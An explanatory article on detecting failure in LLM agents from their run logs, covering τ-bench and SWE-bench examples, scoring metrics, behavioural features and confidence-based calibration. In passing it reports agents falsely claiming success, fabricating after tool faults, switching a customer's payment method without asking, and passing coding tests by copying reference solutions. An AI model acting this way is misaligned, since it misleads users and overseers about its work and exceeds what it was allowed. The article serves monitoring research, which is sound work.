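# Detecting failure in LLM agents from their trajectories: features, labelled logs and limits of access

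## What does a trajectory record, and what counts as failure?

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as a search, a command or a message, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to repair code, operate websites and serve customers. A run is one attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the results it received. Failure detection aims to determine from that record whether a run is failing or has already failed.

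Agent failures are often hard to notice when they happen. A conventional program usually throws an exception at the point of failure, but an agent can make a bad decision early and keep producing fluent output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences may surface only many steps later.

### One run, step by step

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to move booking 123 to 7 March. Under the airline's policy, a change is free within 24 hours and costs $50 after that.

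| Step | Agent's action | What comes back | Booking 123 in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | The customer's request | 5 March |
| 1 | Looks up the booking | Los Angeles, 5 March, $200 | 5 March |
| 2 | States the $50 fee and asks whether to proceed | The customer agrees | 5 March |
| 3 | Calls the update tool with the new date | The tool's reply | 7 March |
| 4 | Confirms the new date and the fee | The conversation ends | 7 March |

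A step is one action together with the response to it. Write aₜ for the action at step t, oₜ for the observation that follows, and sₜ for the state of the environment afterwards. A run of n steps is then the sequence

s₀, a₁, o₁, s₁, a₂, o₂, s₂, …, aₙ, oₙ, sₙ

with a label y in {0,1}, where 1 means that the run achieved its task and 0 that it failed. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use this form and add one more item at each step: the log-probabilities, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (word or word fragment) it produced.

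A detector normally has access to only part of the sequence. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) splits the state into a log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and the system's database, which the agent can inspect only through its tools. The last column of the table belongs to the database. The detector is left with the request q followed by actions and observations: (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ). A prefix is this sequence cut off after step t.

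The label, by contrast, usually depends on what the detector cannot see. Suppose the agent skips step 3 and does everything else as before. The customer reads the same conversation, but the booking still stands at 5 March, and y falls from 1 to 0. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The skipped call still leaves the kind of trace detectors rely on, because the trajectory contains a confirmation with no update before it.

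### What each component adds to the record

The model supplies the messages and tool calls. With enough access, an observer can also collect its log-probabilities and hidden states, the internal activation vectors it computes at each token. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) lists the data each step makes available to a monitor: the agent's text, the confidence of its tokens, the tools it called, what they returned, and how long everything took.

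The scaffold is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and turns its text into executable calls. Parsing errors in the scaffold can distort the record. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that an early version of the parser for their airline and retail runs recognised only one of two call formats and logged every tool call as a reply to the user. They fixed it, parsed all the runs again and checked 654 tool returns against the environment's logs. A detector trained on the faulty logs would have learned from runs in which the agent never seemed to use a tool.

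An agent's mistake produces an error message only if the tool checks for it. The standard example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a database, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a customer played by a second language model. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the written policy. For example, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but the tool doesn't check for this, so a forbidden change goes through and looks like any other successful call.

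In τ-bench, the environment includes a database and a simulated customer. The database responds deterministically, but the customer may phrase the same request differently each time, so two runs of one agent on the same task can diverge for reasons outside the agent. The customer can also end a run too early. In one case that Cao and colleagues examined, the simulated customer agreed to a new booking and sent its end-of-conversation signal in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking.

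### Judging, warning and locating

Three different jobs go by the name of failure detection.

Judging a finished run means estimating from the complete trajectory whether y is 0. Warning means doing so from a prefix, while the run is still going. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines warning as estimating, after each step, the probability that the run will end in failure within H further steps, and raising an alarm the first time the estimate reaches a threshold. With H = 3 the monitor looks for imminent failure, and with H unlimited it looks for eventual failure. Step attribution identifies the step at which a failed run went wrong, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the decisive step.

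One run that Huang and colleagues replay shows how much the answers can differ. The agent had to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It called a tool that did not exist, repeated repairs it had already tried, never switched the phone off its 2G network mode, and handed the case over unsolved at step 20. The monitor first raised an alarm at step 13, and the final verdict came at step 20. Neither step number identifies the mistake, which was largely an omission.

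Attribution also requires first judging whether a run failed. Advani (2026) points out in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that methods for locating errors start from runs already known to have failed, whereas an operator with many apparently finished runs must first find out which of them failed.

### Kinds of failure

Failures are easiest to notice when a tool returns an error. In one retail run from Naagarajan and Streif, the agent tried to exchange items using a placeholder order number, #W0000000, that it had never looked up. The tool reported that no such order existed, and the agent soon gave up.

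An error in the trajectory does not always mean that the run failed, though, because agents sometimes recover. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports correct recovery in 19–68% of runs with a tool fault, and confident fabrication in 6–26%. Errors alert the agent as well as the observer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which experimenters planted faults in the tools of six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had no fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often the wrong value itself prompted the report.

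A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without an error, crash or warning. Naagarajan and Streif divide silent failures into omissions, where the agent stops while it could still have succeeded, and harmful actions, where a step puts the goal out of reach. In one omission, one of their airline agents looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human. It raised no error, but it never made the required change to the reservation. Yao and colleagues give an example of a harmful action. A customer wants to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanges one item first, and the call succeeds, but the agent can then no longer exchange the other item.

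Authors disagree about which failures count as silent. Naagarajan and Streif include the polite hand-off, since it triggers no alarm in ordinary monitoring software. Advani classifies failures by the agent's closing message and would call the same hand-off an "honest failure", reserving "false success" for runs in which the agent claims to have done something it did not do. Among 1,730 failures on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, false success made up 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change things. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and about a fifth of the failures fitted neither class cleanly. Hand checks of 200 clear cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. Because the two definitions only partly overlap, a rate of "silent failure" from one paper can't be compared directly with a rate from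 the other.

Some runs pass but perhaps should not. In τ-bench, a run scores 1 if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting these conditions may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return without asking for the customer's consent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, has a language model grade compliance with the policy but gives that grade no weight in the score.

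In one passing run from Cao and colleagues, the agent moved a customer to the right flight, and the database matched the expected state. But the agent had told the customer that the flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool's output gave 11 p.m., and when the chosen payment method failed, it switched to another without asking. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success" and find it in 27–78% of passing runs, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues find rule violations in only 21 of 265 passing retail runs (8%). Much of that gap probably arises because Huang and colleagues tested five rules about tool use, while Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs for misquoting the policy or leaving a question unanswered. Some violations are minor, such as when agents in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) added two prices without calling the required calculator.

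Similar cases occur with coding agents. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses "lucky pass" for a correct patch reached through blind retries or without proper checking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses "unearned pass" for runs that pass the grader without properly solving the task, for instance by copying the reference solution from the project's version history. All of these are mainly a labelling problem, because they carry y = 1 and a detector trained on such labels learns to treat them as successes.

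### How to score a detector

A detector gives each run a score, and a higher score means that failure is more likely. For example, two failed runs might score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs 0.6 and 0.2.

To act on the scores, an operator picks a threshold and flags every run above it. Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that failed. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the runs that scored 0.9 and 0.6, so all three measures are one half.

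AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. The four runs form four pairs of one failed and one successful run. The failed run at 0.9 scores higher than both successful runs, and the failed run at 0.4 scores higher than the successful run at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

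AUROC does not depend on how common failure is, so it is useful for comparisons, but it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their detector, set to flag 10% of successful runs, has a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. At the 1% rate, the detector would catch about six of the 10 failures in 1,000 runs and falsely flag 99 of the 990 successes.

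The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) does reflect this. It summarises how precision changes as the threshold is lowered and recall rises. In the example, the detector catches the first failure at a precision of 1, but to catch the second it must also flag the success scored 0.6, which lowers precision to 2/3. Averaging these two precisions gives an AUPRC of about 0.83. Guessing scores roughly the share of failures in the data, here 0.5, so an AUPRC of 0.4 could be excellent on a benchmark where failures are rare but no better than guessing where they are common.

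The remaining two measures apply when the score is meant as a probability, and they concern calibration. If a score is well calibrated, about 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of failure do fail. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and success as 0, so lower is better. For the four runs it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4, or about 0.19. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into bins by stated probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its runs that failed, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on the choice of bins. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.25 and the ECE is 0.225.

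A detector can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell failed runs from successful ones. If it gave all four runs a probability of 0.5, its ECE would be a perfect 0, because half of them did fail, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score would be 0.25. Real results can show a similar pattern. On a benchmark of very hard exam questions, the best calibrator from Zhang and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.031 but an AUROC of only 0.644.

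### Older versions of the problem

Predicting failure from a log of events is older than LLM agents. Predictive process monitoring forecasts how a half-finished business process, such as an insurance claim, will continue and end. Log-anomaly detection fits a model to a computer system's normal event logs and flags sequences that are improbable under that model.

Huang and colleagues tested four methods on agent trajectories. These were a recurrent neural network from process monitoring, the log-anomaly detectors DeepLog and LogBERT, and a simpler statistical detector. The recurrent network performed best of the four on every benchmark. Its input for each step was a short code for the tool and its status. A similar network that was given a fuller record of each step, including arguments and results, scored 13 to 22 percentage points higher in AUPRC.

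## Which action and tool-call patterns go with failure?

Much of the evidence on behaviour and failure comes from coding agents, because the SWE-bench Verified benchmark has produced a large public collection of their trajectories. The benchmark consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and a copy of the project's code, and succeeds if its patch passes the benchmark's tests. Teams that submit results to the public leaderboard also publish their trajectories, so anyone can compare successful and failed runs.

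### From a log to numbers

A statistical detector needs numbers, so the commands, file contents and error messages in a log have to be encoded first. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, used text-matching rules to replace each step with one of 13 symbols, across 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the symbols for edits and tests record both the agent's action and its result.

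| Kind of step | What the symbols distinguish |
|---|---|
| Reading code | Browsing a whole file (Lb), reading a chosen part of one (Lt), searching |
| Editing | A clean edit (P), an edit that causes a syntax error (Ps) or an import error (Pi), a further edit to the same file (Pr) |
| Checking | A test run that passes (Vp), fails (Vf) or crashes (Ve), a script that reproduces the bug (Vr) |
| Other | Setting up the environment (E), anything else, such as changing directory or submitting the patch (G) |

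An earlier scheme, from *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), sorts actions into eight categories, such as "search" and "run tests", but doesn't record their results, so an agent whose tests keep failing looks the same as one whose tests pass.

Suppose that an agent opens a file, reads one function in it and makes an edit that breaks the syntax. It repairs the syntax and runs a test, which fails. It then edits twice without testing, fails the test again, edits once more and passes. The ten steps become:

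Lb Lt Ps Pr Vf Pr Pr Vf Pr Vp

Three features follow by counting.

- **Reading before editing.** Two steps come before the first edit, so the value is 2.
- **Untested edits.** The agent makes five edits and follows two of them directly with another edit, so the value is 2/5 = 0.4.
- **Error trend.** The errors are Ps, Vf and Vf. Two fall in the first five steps and one in the last five, so the error rate goes from 0.4 to 0.2 and the trend is −0.2.

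A detector receives a row of these numbers for each run, together with the outcome label, and learns how much weight to give each number. Reducing a run to these numbers removes information about whether the agent read the right function and whether the test checked anything relevant.

Even so, the symbols can distinguish runs of similar length. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on a Django bug that needed a one-line fix. Both agents used the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and they took 37 and 36 actions. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The agent running GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 edits with syntax errors, never ran the project's tests, and failed. But GPT-4 is a much older model, so the contrast may mostly reflect the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Many of the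 results below are open to the same doubt.

### Errors

The number of errors was a poor guide to failure in one large collection of agent runs. In *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, Thakur (2026) computed more than 40 features from 48,580 public runs by 134 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified. This is an exploratory analysis on a personal blog, and Thakur presents the effect sizes as a source of hypotheses. The main behavioural results come from runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, because its agents write out the most reasoning.

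Thakur compares successful and failed runs on each feature using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(|d|/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The total number of errors had a d of −0.14, which under these assumptions corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing.

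The error trend separated failed runs from successful ones better, with a d of 0.43 after Thakur controlled for run length, or an AUROC of about 0.62. In the ten-step example, moving one failed test from the first half to the second would leave the count at three but change the trend from −0.2 to +0.2. Thakur found that successful and failed runs had similar error rates until the final third, when errors fell sharply in the successful runs and stayed high in the failed ones.

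That timing makes the trend less useful. A coding agent usually stops soon after its tests pass, so a late fall in errors may mostly reflect that the agent has finished the job. Thakur also identified errors by matching keywords, which can miss real errors and count harmless text as errors.

It may help to record the kind of step in which each error occurs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, compared error rates for each kind of step in 2,000 SWE-agent runs. The rate for editing steps was 49% in failed runs and 37% in successful ones. An alarm on every error would be nearly useless, because errors are common in successful runs too.

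### Repetition and loops

In one failed run from Thakur's collection, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent its last 15 actions in a loop of editing a script, running it and getting an error, with nearly identical code each time. Between steps 47 and 53 it wrote "The changes look good" four times. It stopped at step 56 with the bug unfixed.

Bouzenia and Pradel found that repeated actions were more common in failed runs for all three coding agents they studied. In RepairAgent, repeats made up 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover the figures were 7.3% and zero, and for OpenHands 1.3% and 0.5%. Running the same test twice is wasted effort if the code has not changed but good practice if it has, so a feature that only compares commands would not distinguish these cases.

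On other kinds of task, loops can go with success. Cho and colleagues counted them in several public datasets:

| Runs | Loops per successful run | Loops per failed run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 17.1 | 21.5 |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 28.1 | 21.0 |

On WebArena, failed runs tended to have fewer loops than successful ones. A detector that treated more loops as a sign of failure would have an AUROC of 0.289, well below the chance level of 0.5. Cho and colleagues suggest that loops on websites reflect productive exploration. Failed runs may also have fewer loops because agents that give up early have less time to loop, since the detector uses the number of loops rather than their rate.

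Even among coding agents, loop detection misses a large share of failures. When Cho and colleagues grouped the failed SWE-agent runs by their features, 44% fell into a group that was stuck in editing loops and averaged 99 steps. The other 56% averaged 29 steps, and nearly all of them were silent failures, in which the agent submitted a patch in the normal way but the patch was wrong.

A high failure rate in the data can also make a loop detector look better than it is. Cho and colleagues tested a rule that flags a run when it cycles too much among too few kinds of step. On SWE-agent, the rule had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%.

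### Returning to the same file

Thakur reports that failed SWE-agent runs more often cycle through the same files without changing anything between visits. This signal, like several others Thakur reports, weakens or disappears in OpenHands, a different scaffold. An agent may return to a file because it is lost or because the bug is in that file.

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate failures to find the right code from failures to fix it. They compared 16,758 coding runs with the reference patches, which are the fixes the projects adopted. For the five more capable models, in two scaffolds, 60–69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified came from runs in which the agent edited the right functions but got the repair wrong.

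Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures of this kind from SWE-agent. In the largest group, 39.7%, the agent undid its own progress. In most of these runs, it edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In 97 runs, later changes undid an edit that closely resembled the reference patch. In five of these, the agent had written exactly the reference patch, and all five earlier patches passed the benchmark's tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

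Neither the number of file visits nor the length of the run can identify cases where the agent loses a nearly correct edit. Such losses were equally common in short and long runs. Kim and colleagues need the reference patch to find them, which an operator fixing a new bug does not have. A detector could instead measure the share of the agent's edited lines that survive to the end of the run. This would catch the thrashing, but it would also penalise an agent that rightly discards a bad idea.

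### Reading before editing

The better coding agents usually read code before they change it. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (correlation +0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

These correlations have one data point per agent, so they show that strong agents tend to read first, but not that a given agent is more likely to succeed on runs where it reads more. Mehtiyev and Assunção find that each agent keeps its own habits whatever the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent starts editing immediately, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waits until about the tenth step. A feature that mostly identifies the agent does little to help an operator who runs only one agent detect its failures.

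Thakur's data allow a comparison within each model. In the raw figures, searching the code before the first edit looks like excellent advice:

| Model in SWE-agent | Success when it searched first | Success when it edited first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

The advantage of searching first is 12 or 13 percentage points for every model. When Thakur compared only tasks of similar difficulty, it shrank to 1–2 points. Agents were more likely to search first on easy tasks, perhaps because easy bug reports tend to contain an obvious search term. In the table, Claude 3.5 also did better when it edited first than GPT-4 did when it searched first, so the choice of model mattered more than the first action.

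A feature can help detect failure without causing it, for example by indicating that a task is hard. But an operator who made every agent search first because of the raw table would probably gain very little.

### Editing without testing

Thakur finds that chains of consecutive edits with no test between them are more common in failed runs. Bouzenia and Pradel describe the same pattern and a related one, in which the agent finishes without properly checking that its fix works. A plausible explanation is that an agent that does not test cannot learn that it is wrong.

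Some agents, however, never run tests. The version of AutoCodeRover that Bouzenia and Pradel studied has no testing stage, so its successful runs lack tests just as its failed runs do. Mehtiyev and Assunção find that agents that spend more of their steps on checking solve more tasks (+0.50). An exception is the Trae scaffold with the Doubao model, which spent 0.1% of its steps on checks and solved 78% of the tasks.

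Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked at this more closely, and their results are awkward for anyone who wants to use testing as a sign of health. They took 3,000 runs by six models in a minimal scaffold that leaves the decision to test almost entirely to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of them. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. (An agent can also use the project's existing tests, which Chen and colleagues did not count here.)

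Among runs in which the agent wrote tests, it executed them an average of 6.45 times in failed runs and 4.82 times in successful ones. An agent that cannot fix a bug keeps trying, and it runs another test with each attempt. The test results barely helped to tell failed runs from successful ones, since about 21% of executions ended with an error code in failed runs and 20% in successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the agent writes these tests itself, it can misunderstand the bug in the same way in both the patch and the test.

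Chen and colleagues also made small changes to the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files, then ran all 500 tasks again. Depending on the model, agents started or stopped writing tests on 37–93% of tasks. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A detector that had learned to expect tests would therefore raise false alarms when a prompt discouraged them.

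### Vocabulary

The strongest single feature in Thakur's analysis is vocabulary richness, the number of different words in the agent's reasoning divided by the total number of words. An agent that keeps finding new files and forming new ideas will use new words, so its richness will be higher than that of an agent that is stuck and repeating itself. The looping run above used 127 different words out of 2,195, a richness of 0.06.

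Thakur divided 2,904 SWE-agent runs into four equal groups:

| Vocabulary richness | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 10.7% |
| 0.18–0.27 | 24.2% |
| 0.27–0.37 | 33.1% |
| Above 0.37 | 60.2% |

Part of this effect is an artefact of length, because failed runs tend to be longer and richness falls as a text grows and repeats common words such as "the" and "file". Controlling for length reduced Cohen's d from 0.89 to 0.59, which is roughly a drop in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.66 on the same normal-curve assumption as before. Richness remained the strongest feature that Thakur tested, and it was lower in failed runs in seven combinations of model and scaffold, with d between 0.22 and 0.75.

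An AUROC of 0.66 is still modest. If a failed run were paired at random with a successful one, the failed run would have the richer vocabulary about a third of the time. Thakur also points out that comparing successes and failures on the same task would be a stronger test, because controlling for length does not remove every difference between tasks.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Many scaffolds prompt the model to write a short thought before each action. An agent may write that it will run the tests relevant to a bug and then run unrelated ones. If those pass, it may wrongly conclude that the bug is gone.

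Bouzenia and Pradel looked for such mismatches by hand. They sampled 40 runs from each of three agents, about ten successful and 30 failed, and labelled some 14,000 relationships between thoughts, actions and results. Mismatches were rare but more frequent in failed runs:

| Agent | Mismatched steps, successful runs | Mismatched steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |
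| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |

A single mismatch between an agent's plan and its action can add many iterations to a run. RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug in a Java compression library, and the correct patch was available by iteration 6. The agent planned to refine its fix but submitted an empty one. The result confused it, and it continued until iteration 38.

One of RepairAgent's ten successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. Run length could account for part of the gap, because the failed runs averaged 40 steps and the successful ones 22, which gave the failed runs more chances to contain a mismatch. If every step carried the successful runs' 0.8% risk, about 16% of 22-step runs and 27% of 40-step runs would contain a mismatch. The sample is also small, and by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about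 one time in eight. The zero for AutoCodeRover is weak evidence too, because its runs average six steps, so ten runs contain only about 60 steps.

The three agents used different models, so a difference in behaviour between rows might come from either the scaffold or the model. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) makes this objection to several trajectory studies. The objection does not affect the comparison of successes and failures within each row.

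Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled cases in which the agent ignored the result of its previous action, such as a search result that had no effect on what it did next. These cases made up 6.5% of the relationships between a result and the next action in RepairAgent's failed runs, against 0.9% in its successful ones. They are more common than mismatches, and the gap between failed and successful runs is wider. Identifying either ignored results or mismatches requires a judgement about meaning, so an automatic detector would have to rely on another language model.

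### The order of steps

Most of the features so far are counts or rates. The order of actions may add information, since edit–test–edit–test and edit–edit–test–test have the same counts but are different ways of working. Bouzenia and Pradel examined sequences of four actions. Successful runs tended to mix exploring, explaining, fixing and testing, whereas failed RepairAgent runs often contained one attempted fix after another. But with eight categories of action there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences of four, and most will be too rare to learn from.

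Cho and colleagues get round this by merging histories. They reduce each message in a trajectory to an activity, such as a search, an edit or a call to a particular tool, and build a tree in which every distinct history has its own node. Then they merge all nodes that end in the same activity. Take the run

user → search → edit → search → execute

The tree has two search nodes, one reached directly from the user's request and one reached after an edit. Merging them into a single state turns search → edit → search into a loop. The result is a finite-state machine, a set of states and the moves between them. Cho and colleagues also delete most moves that occurred only once. The machines built from twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states.

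The state is simply the last activity, so the machine remembers one step and nothing earlier. For each state, Cho and colleagues estimate how likely each next activity is:

p = (times this activity came next + 1) / (times any activity came next + number of activities)

Suppose there are four activities (edit, execute, search and submit), and the training runs contain 96 moves out of the edit state: 57 to execute, 29 to search, nine to another edit and one to submit. Adding one to each count gives a probability of 58/100 for executing next and 2/100 for submitting. The surprise of a move is −log₂ p, which is 0.8 bits for executing the code and 5.6 bits for submitting it untested. The average surprise over a run measures how unusual its moves were.

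Checking only whether the machine allows a run's moves detects failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because failed runs make the same kinds of move as successful ones. Cho and colleagues therefore give more features to a gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The features for each state include how often the run visits it, how long the messages are and how often errors occur. Those for the whole run include the average surprise, the largest surprise and the change between halves.

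Nine of the datasets had usable labels. Cho and colleagues trained on 80% of the runs in each and tested on the rest:

| Dataset | Kind of task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Websites | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety (labels mark unsafe runs) | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 0.799 |
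| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding (synthetic) | 0.703 |

The top row is the "up to 0.94" reported in the abstract. Repeated cross-validation within the training runs gave 0.946, so the score does not depend on one lucky split. But Cho and colleagues divided the runs at random, and the telecom data contain attempts by four models at the same tasks. Runs on the same task can therefore be in both the training and test sets, and the classifier may partly learn which tasks are hard. Its score would probably be lower on new tasks.

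The machine also adds little to the telecom result. A small neural network that received only the frequency of each activity, the length of the run and a measure of its variety reached 0.962 in cross-validation, compared with 0.969 with the machine's features. The gain was larger on τ²-bench retail, from 0.747 to 0.800, but some or all of the improvement may come from message lengths and error rates, which the machine's features include and the simpler set lacks.

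Some features describe how a run ended rather than what went wrong. On SWE-agent, the feature with the most weight in a simple linear model was whether the run reached the submit command. Cho and colleagues excluded a tenth dataset, of phone navigation, from the comparison because the last action in each run recorded success or failure outright, which gave an AUROC of 1.

The fairest test of order alone compares counts of single activities with counts of pairs on the SWE-agent runs. Single activities gave an AUROC of 0.702 in cross-validation, and pairs gave 0.699. A score based only on how likely each move is in successful and failed runs reached 0.626 on held-out runs, compared with 0.813 for the machine's full set of features. For these coding agents, most of the signal comes from how often an agent does each thing and what its actions return, and the order of steps adds little.

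## What do confidence signals at each step add?

Counts of edits, errors and repeated actions record what an agent did, and confidence signals add how certain the model was at each step. In principle, these signals could expose a bad decision that raises no error. Some come from the probabilities that the model computes as it writes, and others from estimates that the agent states in words.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

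A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. Suppose the three tokens of a short reply had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which average −0.34. Converting that average back to a probability gives e^−0.34 = 0.71, a typical confidence per token. Averaging keeps a long message from looking less certain than a short one merely because it has more tokens.

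These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as content. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that splits its probability among the three will seem uncertain even though they all give the same answer.

Stated confidence is easier to collect. A developer can prompt the agent to add a percentage to its answer, such as "Confidence: 85%". This works with any model, but the percentage may not match how often the agent is right.

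### Why the last step can look safe

Both signals depend on everything already in the agent's context, including its mistakes. In the airline example, an agent that skips the update to booking 123 can still write a fluent confirmation. The tokens of that message may be highly probable, because a confirmation usually comes at that point in such a conversation.

An early mistake could raise an agent's later confidence. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes how a confident but wrong action can lead to a misleading tool result, which makes the agent look more certain at the next step. Mao gives this as a reason for planned experiments, so it is a plausible mechanism rather than a finding.

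Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a task has three subgoals, all of which must succeed, with chances of success of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. If they are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, whereas an estimate based only on the last step would be 0.95. Independence is a strong assumption, but even without it the task can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely subgoal, so its chance of success is at most 0.6.

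In one run, the agent had to work out the frequency of the last note of a German folk song, sung with each interval perfectly in tune with the note before. An error in any interval would carry through to the end. The agent answered about 343 Hz when the correct answer was about 258 Hz, but the average confidence of its last step was 0.973.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang and colleagues built Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) to use the confidence of every step. HTC starts from the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a run, including the likeliest alternatives at each position. It summarises each step by its average confidence and by how much confidence varies among the step's tokens. It then turns these summaries into 48 features for the whole run:

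| Family | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change across steps | 19 | The average, largest and smallest change in confidence from one step to the next, and the overall change from first step to last |
| First and last positions | 14 | Seven statistics for the first step and the same seven for the last |
| Stability within a step | 10 | How unevenly confidence is spread over a step's tokens, averaged over the run, and how much this varies between steps |
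| Structure | 5 | The number of steps, and the number of tokens in them |

If a run's average confidence at four successive steps is 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, the changes between steps are −0.30, +0.20 and +0.15. The minimum-change feature is therefore −0.30, which preserves the dip at the second step. That dip isn't apparent from the last step's high confidence or the reasonable overall average of 0.81.

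A logistic model converts the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

Training chooses the weights w and the intercept b to fit runs with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 runs per benchmark, few enough for 48 weights to fit noise, so they add a penalty for large weights, called regularisation. HTC-Full's penalty shrinks the weights but keeps every feature. HTC-Reduced's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving an average of 14 features on SimpleQA, 23 on GPQA and eight on HLE.

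Zhang and colleagues also tested two neural networks that use the raw sequence of probabilities instead. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 runs, both had larger errors and less stable results than HTC.

### Results on three benchmarks

The agents in these tests answered questions by writing Python code that could call tools such as web search. SimpleQA contains short factual questions. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, given here without their multiple-choice options. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), described earlier, contains very hard exam questions. A language model graded the answers, and on a sample its grades matched those of human experts 90–95% of the time.

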